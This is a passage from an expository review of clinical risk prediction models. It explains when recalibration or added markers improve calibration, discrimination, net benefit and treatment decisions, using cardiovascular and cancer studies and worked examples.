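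Li and colleagues report that the extended models nevertheless had better calibration curves and would lead to better treatment decisions. The comparison does not show that the markers were responsible, because the extended models were also recalibrated. The researchers fitted new Cox models in Kailuan with the markers and the old prognostic index as covariates, which gave each model a local baseline and a local slope. They then compared these models with the original American and Chinese equations, which had not been recalibrated. Recalibration alone had already brought predictions close to the observed risks in this cohort. A fair test of the markers would compare two models fitted to the same people, one with the markers and one without.

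### Why strong predictors can add so little

A marker can be clearly associated with an event and still predict poorly who will have it, because marker levels usually overlap heavily between patients who go on to have the event and those who do not. In *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, Hingorani (2025) quantifies this for polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many DNA variants on disease risk.

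Marker levels often follow a bell curve with the same spread in people who develop the disease and people who don't. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is then the logarithm of the odds ratio per standard deviation. A typical polygenic score has an odds ratio of about 1.6 and an AUC of only 0.62. If the cut-off is set so that 5% of unaffected people test positive, the score detects 11% of those who will develop the disease. Detecting 80% at the same false-positive rate would require an odds ratio of about 12, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.96.

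A marker adds even less when the model already ranks patients fairly well. If the marker is independent of the existing prognostic index, the variances add up. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the old index and $\beta$ as the log hazard ratio per standard deviation of the marker, the earlier approximation becomes

$$C_{\text{new}} \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + \beta^2}{2}}\right)$$

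The next table applies this to a model that starts with a C-index of 0.719.

| Hazard ratio per standard deviation | C-index of the marker alone | C-index of the extended model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.54 | 0.722 | 0.003 |
| 1.3 | 0.57 | 0.729 | 0.010 |
| 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.748 | 0.029 |
| 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.776 | 0.057 |

A marker with a hazard ratio of 1.6 gives a C-index 0.13 above chance on its own but adds less than 0.03 to an existing model. Real markers also tend to overlap with covariates already in the model, which reduces the gain further. The triglyceride-glucose index, for instance, partly duplicates the information in a diabetes diagnosis. Gains at the top of the table are also hard to detect. The C-indices for men in Kailuan had a margin of error of ±0.008, more than twice the gain in the first row.

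Place of residence, by contrast, added much more to the WHO model in China.

### Do small gains matter?

Ritchie, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Combined clinical, metabolomic, and polygenic scores for cardiovascular risk prediction*, argue that new covariates improve ranking. They studied 297,463 people in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, of whom 8,919 had a first cardiovascular event within ten years. SCORE2 had a C-index of 0.719. The researchers added polygenic scores, eleven ordinary blood tests, and scores based on 106 measurements of fats and other substances in the blood ("metabolic scores" in the table). They estimated the weights in just over half of the people and applied them to the rest, but the published results pool both parts.

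The last two columns show the net share of people who moved to a higher risk category under the European guideline. Moving up improves classification for people who later had an event and worsens it for people who did not.

| Added to SCORE2 | Gain in C-index (95% interval) | Moved up, event | Moved up, no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygenic scores | 0.009 (0.008–0.011) | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Metabolic scores | 0.010 (0.009–0.012) | 8.9% | 2.0% |
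| Eleven blood tests | 0.014 (0.012–0.015) | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| All of them | 0.024 (0.022–0.027) | 16.7% | 3.1% |

The best single marker, a kidney-function test called cystatin C, gained 0.006.

Ritchie and colleagues then modelled screening in the United Kingdom, assuming that statins prevent one in five events. With SCORE2 alone, treating the high-risk group would prevent 208 events for every 100,000 people screened. Adding the polygenic scores raises this to 254, and adding all the new predictors raises it to about 380, even though the C-index changes only slightly.

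Using the extended models prevents more events partly because more people receive statins. The number of people treated for each event prevented stays at 22, so preventing 380 events instead of 208 means treating about 8,400 people instead of 4,600. The percentages in the table are also easy to misread, because people without an event vastly outnumber those with one. With all the markers, about 1,500 future cases moved up, along with about 9,000 people who had no event. Raising everyone's predicted risk would produce the same pattern without improving the ranking.

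But better ranking must account for some of the benefit, because the number treated per event prevented did not rise. It normally would if doctors treated more people by lowering the SCORE2 threshold, since the extra patients would have lower predicted risks than those already on treatment.

Hingorani uses an earlier study by Sun and colleagues to reach the opposite conclusion about polygenic scores. In that study, a model with conventional covariates and a 10% risk threshold detected 60% of future cases at a false-positive rate of 24%. Adding a polygenic score raised detection to 61% and lowered the false-positive rate to 23%. On the same assumption about statins, the number of events prevented per 100,000 people rises by 17, from 957 to 974, which is one more event prevented for every 5,882 people genotyped.

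The figures from Ritchie and colleagues imply that the high-risk group under SCORE2 included only about 16% of future events, so there was far more room to find additional cases than in the other study's model, which already detected 60%. Hingorani's count also leaves out the benefit of fewer false positives. If the false-positive rate falls by one percentage point, roughly 900 fewer people in every 100,000 take statins when they were not about to have an event. This number is approximate because the published rates are rounded, but it may matter more than the 17 events.

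Hingorani also objects that simpler policies could do as well. According to Hingorani, age alone ranks people about as well as the full cardiovascular models, and offering preventive drugs to everyone over 50 requires no risk score. For breast cancer, lowering the age of first screening from 50 to 48 would find about as many extra cancers as genotyping all women in their forties and screening the fifth with the highest polygenic scores. This is a strong argument against genotyping whole populations for this purpose, but a weaker one against the eleven blood tests, which improved prediction more than the polygenic scores did and which many laboratories already run.

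The gain from adding markers also depends on the starting model. When Ritchie and colleagues used QRISK3, a British model with more covariates than SCORE2, only 16 of 277 individual markers significantly raised the C-index, compared with 66 for SCORE2. The markers also moved far fewer future cases into a higher risk category. The review *Polygenic risk scores for cardiovascular disease* puts the usual C-index gain from polygenic scores at 0.01 to 0.03 and concludes that their association with disease is well established but their clinical usefulness is not. Both sides' estimates of events prevented come from models. A gain in the C-index cannot by itself establish clinical usefulness, which also depends on how many people cross a treatment threshold and what else the money could fund.

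### Choosing between recalibration and new information

Checking calibration and discrimination separately in the same new patients usually shows which kind of update to try first.

| Result in new patients | Example | Update to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Good calibration, poor separation | Rotterdam model in Germany: observed-to-predicted ratio 1.02, AUC 0.678 | Add information |
| Good separation, wrong level | China-PAR for women in Kailuan: C-index 0.738, predictions almost twice the observed risk | Recalibrate |
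| Right on average, wrong for some types of patient | Framingham equations in Austria: risk too low for older women | Re-estimate the weights |

A model may separate patients poorly only because the patients are similar. Nieboer and colleagues checked for this by simulating the concordance a model would have if its predictions were exactly right. For a fixed time, the formula for the AUC limit gives the equivalent benchmark from the predicted risks, without a simulation.

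A model can be well calibrated without using all the information in its covariates. A model that gives everyone the average risk is calibrated, for example, even though it ignores the covariates. Before paying for a new test, researchers can refit the weights in a large sample, adding nonlinear terms and interactions, and measure concordance in held-out patients. If concordance barely improves, the existing covariates probably can't make the ranking much better.

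To assess an added marker, McLernon and colleagues recommend comparing the models with and without it in independent data. They advise reporting the changes in discrimination and the index of prediction accuracy, and comparing the calibration curves and the effect on treatment decisions.

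## What recalibration changes in treatment decisions

Doctors use predicted risks in two main ways to choose whom to treat. They may treat everyone whose risk is above a fixed threshold, as statin guidelines recommend. Or they may offer a fixed number of places, for example in a prevention programme, to the patients with the highest risk. Recalibration can change who gets treatment when doctors use a fixed threshold, but not when they fill a fixed number of places.

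### Fixed thresholds and fixed capacity

Suppose that, in the 300-patient example, a clinic treats every patient whose ten-year risk is at least 30%. The last column shows how many events would happen without treatment.

| Group of 100 | Original risk | Treated | Recalibrated risk | Treated | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 19% | No | 10% | No | 10 |
| Middle risk | 36% | Yes | 20% | No | 20 |
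| High risk | 64% | Yes | 40% | Yes | 40 |

Recalibration cuts the number of people treated from 200 to 100 and the number of future events among those treated from 60 to 40.

A clinic with exactly 100 places would choose the high-risk group for treatment using either set of predictions. Without treatment, 40 people in this group would have the event. The clinic would select the same people after any recalibration that applies one strictly increasing function to everyone. If a national programme recalibrated each region separately, as in the Chinese study of the WHO model, different people could get the places.

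Better ranking can help when places are limited. If the clinic had only 50 places and drew lots among the high-risk group, it would treat 20 future cases on average. With the blood test from the previous section, it could pick the 50 patients whose risk is 60% and treat 30 future cases.

Accurate risks still help a clinic with limited places estimate how much good treatment would do. If treatment prevents one event in five, the original predictions imply that treating the high-risk group would prevent about 13 events, but the true number is 8. A clinic with 200 places would also learn that the second hundred patients have a risk of only 20%, and might decide to leave those places empty.

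The clinic with the 30% threshold could select the same 100 patients without recalibrating by treating everyone whose original risk is above 51%, which corresponds to a recalibrated risk of 30%. But doctors would still tell those patients that their risk is 64%.

### Net benefit

Treating 100 people instead of 200 is an improvement only if the treatment avoided matters more than the events missed. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) put the two on one scale using an "exchange rate" implied by the treatment threshold.

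Let $B$ be the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the event, and $H$ the harm of treating one who would not. For a patient with risk $q$, treatment is worthwhile if $qB$ is greater than $(1-q)H$. At the threshold $t$ the two are equal, so

$$\frac{H}{B} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a treatment threshold of 30%, the harm of treating seven people unnecessarily equals the benefit of treating three who need it.

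Net benefit uses this ratio to subtract the unnecessary treatments from the useful ones. With $TP$ as the number of treated patients who would have the event, $FP$ as the number of treated patients who would not, and $n$ as the number of patients in total, it is

$$\text{NB}(t) = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For the 300 patients, the result before and after recalibration is

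$$\text{NB}_{\text{before}} = \frac{60}{300} - \frac{140}{300} \times \frac{3}{7} = 0 \qquad \text{NB}_{\text{after}} = \frac{40}{300} - \frac{60}{300} \times \frac{3}{7} = 0.048$$

At this threshold, the original model is no better than treating nobody, which also has a net benefit of 0. The gain of 0.048 is equivalent to finding 48 more future cases per 1,000 patients without treating anyone unnecessarily.

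The 20 future cases that the clinic no longer treats are all in the middle-risk group. Treating them would mean also treating 80 patients who would not have the event. If the harm of one unnecessary treatment is 3/7 of the benefit of treating one future case, the harm to those 80 outweighs the benefit of treating 34 future cases, and the group contains only 20.

If treatment prevents one event in five, treating the middle-risk group prevents 4 of its 20 events, or one for every 25 people treated. In the high-risk group, it prevents one for every 12.5. Treatment lowers the risk of a patient at the clinic's 30% threshold by 6 percentage points, so the threshold implies treating at most about 17 people to prevent one event, fewer than the 25 needed in the middle-risk group.

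If a doctor still finds it unacceptable to leave those 20 patients untreated, the doctor's real threshold is 20% or lower. The solution is to lower the threshold and apply it to the recalibrated risks, since doctors who use inflated risks treat more people without anyone having decided how many are worth treating.

When a model underestimates risk, more people are treated after recalibration. If the original model had predicted half the true cumulative hazard, its risks would have been 5%, 11% and 23%, and the clinic would have treated nobody. After recalibration, the clinic would have treated the 100 high-risk patients, which would have raised net benefit by the same 0.048.

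### Decision curves

Patients and doctors weigh harms and benefits differently, so researchers usually calculate net benefit at a range of thresholds. A decision curve is a graph of the results. The next table gives five points on the curves for the 300 patients.

| Threshold | Number treated, before / after | Net benefit, before | Net benefit, after | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
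| 5% | 300 / 300 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 15% | 300 / 200 | 0.098 | 0.118 | 0.098 |
| 30% | 200 / 100 | 0 | 0.048 | −0.095 |
| 38% | 100 / 100 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.237 |
| 50% | 100 / 0 | −0.067 | 0 | −0.533 |

At treatment thresholds of 5% and 38%, recalibration doesn't change who is treated, because every group stays on the same side of the threshold. At 50%, using the original model is worse than treating nobody, because it leads to treating people with a 40% risk when treatment is worthwhile only above 50%.

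Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites net benefit in a form that makes such results easier to understand. If $s$ is the share of patients treated and $o$ is the event rate among them,

$$\text{NB}(t) = \frac{s}{1-t}\,(o - t)$$

Using a model is therefore better than treating nobody if and only if the event rate among the people it selects is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if and only if the event rate among the people it leaves out is below the threshold. In the example, the 200 people the original model selects at the 30% threshold have an event rate of exactly 30%, so its net benefit is 0. When some patients are censored, researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier risk of the selected patients as $o$.

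In *Calibration of risk prediction models* (2015), Van Calster and Vickers tested the effect of miscalibration in simulations of 500,000 patients with known true risks. They distorted the risks by adding a constant to the log-odds or multiplying the log-odds by a slope, which left the ranking unchanged. Every distortion lowered net benefit overall. The simulated risks were continuous, unlike those in the three-group example, so some patients were always close enough to the threshold to end up on the wrong side.

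Some of the distorted models were worse than using no model. Overestimation could make a model worse than treating nobody at thresholds above the average event rate, and underestimation could make it worse than treating everyone at thresholds below that rate. Predictions that were too extreme could have both effects. Predictions that were too close together never made a model worse than using none, because they lead doctors to treat nearly everyone at low thresholds and nearly nobody at high ones. Miscalibration was less harmful when the model discriminated well.

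For a single decision, only the risks near the threshold need to be right. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, among all recalibrated versions of a score that rises with the event rate, net benefit at a threshold is highest if and only if the score is calibrated at that threshold. Telling a patient with a 40% risk that it is 64% does not affect a treatment decision made at a 30% threshold. The ICI averages errors over all patients, so it can improve without changing any treatment decisions, or barely change when those decisions improve a lot.

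Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example from testicular cancer. After chemotherapy, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation doesn't help if the remaining tissue is benign. A model built on 150 Norwegian patients predicts the chance of benign tissue. Among 315 patients in Indiana, it had an AUC of 0.77 but a calibration slope of 0.53, so its predictions were much too extreme.

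Suppose surgeons skipped the operation whenever the predicted chance of benign tissue was above a threshold. At thresholds between 65% and 90%, using the model would have been worse than operating on everyone. Surgeons might plausibly use these thresholds, since few would leave the nodes in place unless they were fairly sure the tissue was benign. The model was also harmful at thresholds up to 15%. After recalibration, it was no longer harmful at any threshold. This result is somewhat optimistic, because the model was recalibrated and tested on the same patients.

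### Four cardiovascular algorithms in 86 cohorts

The largest study of how recalibration affects treatment is *Equalization of four cardiovascular risk algorithms after systematic recalibration* (Pennells, Kaptoge and colleagues, 2018). It combined data on 360,737 people without cardiovascular disease from 86 cohorts in 22 countries. None of the cohorts had been used to develop the four algorithms. Within ten years, 14,564 people had a stroke, a non-fatal heart attack or fatal coronary heart disease.

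The study compared the Framingham score, SCORE, the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) and the Reynolds score, which also uses C-reactive protein and family history. All four ranked people about equally well, and recalibration did not change how any of them ranked people. For the outcome above, the C-index was 0.719 for Framingham and SCORE and 0.723 for PCE. The researchers could calculate the Reynolds score in only 39 cohorts, where its C-index was 0.701, which was 0.002 higher than Framingham's in the same people.

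Calibration differed much more. On average, PCE predicted 1.41 times the observed risk and SCORE predicted 1.52 times, while the Reynolds score slightly underestimated it. In individual cohorts, errors ranged from underestimating risk by more than half to overestimating it by over 400%.

Pennells and colleagues then modelled doctors assessing 100,000 people aged 40 or over, with the age structure of the United States and the event rates of the cohorts. They left out people with diabetes and others who already qualified for statins. They assumed that doctors would offer statins to anyone with a ten-year risk of at least 7.5%, and that statins would prevent one event in five. For the original SCORE, which predicts only fatal events, the threshold was 5%. After recalibration, all four algorithms predicted the same outcome and used the 7.5% threshold.

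| | Framingham | SCORE | PCE | Reynolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk divided by observed risk, before | 1.10 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 0.90 |
| Classed as high risk, before | 32% | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Classed as high risk, after | 22% | 22% | 24% | 23% |
| Event rate in the high-risk group, before | 11% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Event rate in the high-risk group, after | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Events prevented per 100,000 people, before | 690 | 667 | 763 | 704 |
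| Events prevented per 100,000 people, after | 575 | 585 | 625 | 606 |

The last two rows follow from the published numbers of people screened for each event prevented. To prevent one event, 44–51 people would have to start statins with the original algorithms, compared with 37–39 with the recalibrated ones.

As in the worked example, treatment after recalibration is more efficient but prevents fewer events in total. With Framingham, about 10,000 fewer people would take statins and 115 more would have an event, which is one extra event for every 87 people no longer treated. With PCE, it is one for about every 109. At the guideline's treatment threshold of 7.5% risk, cutting risk by one-fifth prevents one event for every 67 people treated, so the people no longer treated would be, on average, below that threshold.

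Recalibration doesn't change how patients are ranked, so raising the threshold on an uncorrected algorithm until it treats 22% of people would select nearly the same group and achieve nearly the same efficiency. The fall from 44–51 to 37–39 therefore doesn't show better selection of patients. Recalibration makes the treatment threshold match the risk level set by the guideline, and the benefit of that depends on whether 7.5% is the right level. If PCE overestimates risk by 41%, a person with a predicted risk of 7.5% has a true risk of about 5.3%. Anyone who thinks statins are worthwhile at 5.3% would conclude that recalibration makes treatment decisions worse unless the threshold is also lowered.

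The Reynolds score had underestimated risk, yet it classed fewer people as high risk after recalibration. Part of the reason is probably the change of outcome. The score was designed to predict operations to reopen or bypass blocked arteries as well as heart attacks and strokes, but the common outcome excludes those operations.

The four recalibrated algorithms classify similar numbers of people as high risk, but not always the same people. Before recalibration, at least one algorithm classified 41% of the population as high risk and all four agreed on 24%, so whether the other 17% were treated depended on which algorithm their doctor used. After recalibration, the shares were 28% and 18%, so the choice of algorithm still affected treatment for 10%. Much of the remaining disagreement must come from differences in how the algorithms rank people.

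All of these benefits were estimated with a model, and nobody has followed patients given the original risks alongside others given the recalibrated ones. Pennells and colleagues assumed that everyone eligible would take statins, and they did not count side effects. They also recalibrated the algorithms on the same cohorts they used to assess them, which may exaggerate the improvement, but stronger drugs or longer treatment would increase the benefit. They noted that there was not yet any randomised evidence that assessing people's cardiovascular risk prevents cardiovascular disease.

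A trial of recalibration would have to record side effects, costs and how people feel about taking a daily drug that is unlikely to help them, as well as heart attacks and strokes. If the original algorithm overestimates risk, clinics using the recalibrated version should see slightly more heart attacks and strokes, about one extra for every 870 people over ten years according to the Framingham figures. A trial that counted only these events would need a huge number of participants to detect the difference, and its results would then make recalibration look harmful.

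### Whether poor ranking or poor calibration is the worse fault

Royston and Altman consider poor discrimination the worse fault because recalibration cannot repair it. Hoessly considers discrimination much harder to improve than calibration. The blood test example from the previous section shows how the two faults interact. Suppose the model with the blood test also predicts twice the true cumulative hazard, and the clinic treats everyone with a risk of at least 30%.

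| Model | Ten-year concordance | Net benefit, not recalibrated | Net benefit, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the blood test | 0.686 | 0 | 0.048 |
| With the blood test | 0.717 | 0 | 0.071 |

Without recalibration, the better ranking adds no net benefit here. Both models overestimate risk so much that the clinic treats 200 people with either one, including 60 who will have events. After recalibration, the blood test adds 0.024 to net benefit. The model without the blood test cannot reach a net benefit of 0.071 however well it is recalibrated, which supports Royston and Altman's point.

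*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) emphasises the harm that miscalibration does to patients. It compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million people in the United Kingdom. QRISK2 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.771. A version of the Framingham score adapted by the British guideline body NICE had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the 20% treatment threshold then in use, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the Framingham version would select 206.

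If the health service could have treated only 110 in every 1,000 men, either model would have given almost the same result. With a fixed risk threshold, the model that ranked people slightly better would have led to nearly twice as much treatment. Van Calster and Vickers describe a British validation by Collins and Altman in which using this Framingham version was worse than treating nobody at thresholds of about 20% and above.

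Royston and Altman's argument depends on somebody recalibrating the model. That requires noticing the error, looking for its cause and obtaining local data, and a doctor using an online calculator can rarely do any of this. Van Calster and colleagues cite systematic reviews which found that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination, so many errors probably go unnoticed. When doctors will use a model as it stands, miscalibration is therefore a more urgent problem than poor discrimination, even though it is easier to fix.

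Discrimination deserves more weight when researchers plan to recalibrate whichever model they choose. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports that poor calibration in individual cohorts lowered each model's net benefit but had little effect on the differences between models that were miscalibrated in similar ways. The comparison of QRISK2 with Framingham had a different result because only one of the two models was miscalibrated.

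Patients also use predicted risks for decisions that involve neither a threshold nor a limited number of places. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples considering in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A model that strongly overestimates the chance of a live birth gives them false hope, however well it ranks couples. In the 300-patient example, the low-risk patients go untreated at the 30% threshold both before and after recalibration, but recalibration corrects the risk they are told from 19% to 10%.

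## Deciding whether to recalibrate a model in use

When a hospital finds that its model's predictions don't match patients' outcomes, it can recalibrate at once or look for the cause first. Van Calster and colleagues recommend considering an update whenever validation shows poor calibration, so that new patients in the same setting get more accurate predictions. Supporters of updating usually favour the smallest change that works. Ensor and colleagues, for example, recommended scaling the baseline. *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020) puts recalibration ahead of revision and extension when data from a new setting arrive in batches.

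*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) objects to adjusting a model before considering why it is wrong. For example, the Framingham score overestimated heart disease risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the score's average risk factors and event rate with those of the new groups, without discussing why the predictions had been too high. The paper points out that this is equivalent to giving the model a coefficient for race, which people usually disapprove of unless there is a strong causal reason.

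### Two hospitals that grade tumours differently

In the main example from Swaminathan and colleagues, Hospital A develops Model X to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds that Model X is miscalibrated for its patients and recalibrates it, producing Model X*. The model was miscalibrated because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently. Which model is better depends on what other hospitals do and what Hospital B will do next.

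| Situation | Better model elsewhere | Better model at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| A's pathology is typical and B's is unusual | X | X* |
| B's pathology is typical and A's is unusual | X* | X* |
| Both approaches are common | The one that matches local pathology | X* |
| Three approaches are common | X, X* or a third version | X* |
| A's pathology is typical and B is about to adopt it | X | X |

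The paper explicitly compares the models at Hospital B only for the last row. The other entries in that column assume that Hospital B's pathology stays the same and that X* fits its patients.

The original model can be better even at Hospital B, as in this invented example. Of 100 patients there, 40 have high-grade tumours by Hospital A's standards and a 40% risk of recurrence. The other 60 have low-grade tumours and a 20% risk. Model X uses the correct risk for each grade, but Hospital B's pathologists also label 30 of the low-grade tumours as high-grade. The model therefore predicts 34 recurrences, and only 28 happen.

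Multiplying the cumulative hazard by 0.79 corrects the total number of predicted recurrences. The recalibrated model, X*, predicts a risk of 33% for tumours labelled high-grade and 16% for the rest. If Hospital B then adopts Hospital A's grading, Model X's predicted risks become exactly right, while X* predicts a total of only 23 recurrences when 28 occur. The new grading also raises concordance from 0.56 to 0.62 with either model, because it separates the patients better.

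The table suggests the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Van Calster and colleagues recommend updating a model for new patients in the setting where it was validated, and in that setting X* is the better model in four of the five situations. The harm comes from using X* at other hospitals, or from keeping it after pathology at Hospital B changes.

Looking for the cause can also show that recalibration is the wrong fix. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a prostate biopsy model in which the weight for family history differed between settings. Research studies recorded almost any relative with prostate cancer, while clinics recorded mainly striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a young close relative. A recorded family history therefore predicted more risk in the clinics. Recalibration cannot correct one covariate's weight, but a hospital could choose the right weight if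 it knew how its doctors recorded family history.

In another example from Swaminathan and colleagues, a model overestimated the risk of delirium in intensive care. They attribute this to differences in admission policies and sedation. A hospital that is about to change its sedation protocol has a good reason to delay recalibrating.

The best reply to Swaminathan and colleagues is that causes are often unknown and patients need usable numbers now. By the end of the EuroSCORE study described earlier, the model predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred, and surgeons could tell that the predictions were too high without fully knowing why. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that finding causes takes expertise and good data that may not be available, but argue that even a partial understanding helps.

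Recalibration is a reasonable temporary measure if the cause of the miscalibration is likely to persist among the patients who will receive the new predictions. The hospital can keep the original prognostic index so that it can reverse the correction later, and it can record when and where the correction applies. If the cause is a data entry error, the hospital should fix the error instead.

An unstable calibration curve is a reason to delay recalibration. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, advises against recalibrating when the curve is erratic or its shape differs between samples. A correction based on such a curve would probably not fit the next group of patients.

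### What a change in patient mix should do

Van Amsterdam's earlier prediction that patient mix affects a prognostic model's discrimination but not its calibration follows from the direction of cause and effect. In prognosis, the covariates usually help cause the outcome, so a new mix of patients changes how common each covariate value is but not the risk at that value. Calibration depends on that risk, whereas discrimination depends on how the covariates differ between patients with and without the event.

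In a simulation by van Amsterdam, a prognostic model's predictions are exactly right in three settings. The average risk is 9% in screening and 33% in both general practice and hospital, but hospital patients are more alike. The earlier formula gives a best possible AUC of 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital. Because the predictions are already right, the lower AUC in hospital is no reason to recalibrate or refit the model.

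In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the symptoms and test results. In the same simulation, a test result averages 1 in people with the disease and 0 in people without it, with the same spread in both groups. The AUC is 0.76 in every setting, but the chance of disease for a given result depends on how common the disease is. A result of 0.5 is equally likely in both groups, so the chance of disease given that result is 20% in screening, where 20% of people have the disease, and 50% in a hospital where half of the patients have it. A model from the screening programme would therefore need recalibrating at the hospital.

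*ARMD-Predict* (2026), which describes a model that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory cultures are ready, includes a correction for this kind of difference. A hospital enters its local prevalence $\pi_{\text{local}}$, and the software replaces the prevalence in the training data:

$$\text{logit}\,p_{\text{local}} = \text{logit}\,p_{\text{model}} - \text{logit}\,\pi_{\text{train}} + \text{logit}\,\pi_{\text{local}}$$

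Applying this formula to a prognostic model can do harm. The covariates of the Rotterdam breast cancer model already accounted for the higher event rate in the German cohort, so the formula would count that difference twice and raise a 50% prediction to 58%. The clinicians' guide recommends recalibration when a population is known to have a different event rate, but that is sound only if the covariates don't already explain the difference.

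If a prognostic model's calibration changes markedly, something other than patient mix has probably changed, such as treatment, the way doctors measure covariates, or a risk factor the model leaves out. This supports Swaminathan and colleagues' advice to look for a cause.

However, van Amsterdam's proof assumes that the original predictions are right for every combination of covariates, a demanding standard that McLernon and colleagues call "utopic". For example, a model that gives everyone a risk of 20% is calibrated in a population where half of the patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 30%. In a clinic where 80% of patients have the higher risk, the event rate is 26%, so the difference in patient mix alone makes the model miscalibrated.

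### When predictions change the outcomes

A prediction can lead doctors to prevent the predicted event. Suppose they offer statins to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 9%, everyone accepts, and statins prevent one event in five. Patients with an untreated risk of 10% then have an event rate of 8%. If the hospital recalibrates the model to these outcomes, these patients' predicted risk falls to 8% and doctors stop offering them statins. Their event rate returns to 10%, and after the next recalibration doctors offer them statins again.

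Leaving treated patients out of the data doesn't solve the problem, because doctors may treat the sicker patients among those with the same predicted risk. The model needs to predict risk under a stated treatment choice, such as no statins. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) explains that this requires large, good-quality randomised trials, or observational data in which researchers have measured everything that influences both treatment and outcome.

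Their paper also describes how a model can harm patients and still rank them well. A medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to select the patients most likely to survive six months, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

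The next table adds invented survival figures for 100 patients with each type of tumour.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because survival now differs more between the two groups. A calibration check would detect a problem, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But recalibrating to the new outcomes would lower the prediction to 20%. The model would then be well calibrated, and withholding radiotherapy would seem even more justified.

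A model's AUC can fall because treatment guided by the model is preventing events. If 100 patients have a 40% risk and another 100 have a 10% risk, a model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. Treating the high-risk group with a drug that prevents one event in five lowers that group's event rate to 32% and the AUC to 0.67. Withdrawing the model because its discrimination had declined would lose the benefit of that treatment.

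van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it has changed nobody's treatment or it has changed treatment only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Their setting is deliberately simple, with one yes-or-no covariate and an earlier policy of treating everyone or nobody. In practice, calibration could also stay the same because other changes offset the effect of treatment.

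Some researchers consider a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which caregivers get access to the model, the best test of the model's effect on outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is easier, but other changes in care may explain the difference. At a minimum, a hospital needs to record which treatments followed which predictions before it uses the outcomes for recalibration.

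### Drift and temporal recalibration

A correction can become outdated just as the original model did. At the start of the EuroSCORE study, observed mortality was 0.73 times the predicted mortality. If surgeons had multiplied every prediction by 0.73 and never updated that factor, the average prediction at the end would have been about 5.6%, still twice the observed 2.8%.

Drift is harder to correct in long-term predictions because observing five-year survival directly requires patients diagnosed at least five years ago, whose early treatment may be out of date. Temporal recalibration, the subject of *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models*, uses only follow-up from a recent period. Newly diagnosed patients supply the event rate for the first year after diagnosis, and patients diagnosed earlier supply the rates for later years.

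The table gives an invented example with a recent period of one year. Each percentage is the share of patients who do not have the event during that year.

| Data used | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed five years ago | 93% | 94% | 95% | 96% | 98% | 22% |
| Everyone's follow-up in the past year | 96% | 96% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 15% |

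The figures for year 5 are the same because they come from the same patients. Researchers keep the model's original weights and re-estimate the baseline from the recent period, so the ranking of patients by predicted risk doesn't change.

Recalibration assumes that the model's weights are still suitable and that current event rates will continue. If survival keeps improving, the recalibrated risks will still be somewhat too high. An unusual year, such as one with a severe epidemic, can also distort them. Using data from a longer period reduces chance variation but includes older data.

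### How many events an update needs

A hospital can also check a ten-year model without waiting ten years. With $t_i$ as the follow-up time of patient $i$ so far and $\hat H_0$ as the model's cumulative baseline hazard, the expected number of events is

$$E = \sum_i \hat H_0(t_i)\,\exp(\text{PI}_i)$$

Dividing the observed number of events by $E$ gives an estimate of $k$, the factor for scaling the baseline hazard. If the model predicts 40 events and 25 occur, the estimate is 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.93. The true event rate could be anywhere from slightly below the predicted rate to less than half the predicted rate.

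The standard error of $\ln k$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ events, and that of the calibration slope is roughly $1/(\sigma\sqrt{d})$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the prognostic index. These approximations can be used to calculate how many events are needed for a chosen margin of error at 95% confidence.

| Quantity | Margin of error | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline factor | ±20% | About 115 |
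| Baseline factor | ±10% | About 420 |
| Slope, model with a C-index of 0.70 | ±0.2 | About 175 |
| Slope, model with a C-index of 0.61 | ±0.2 | About 600 |

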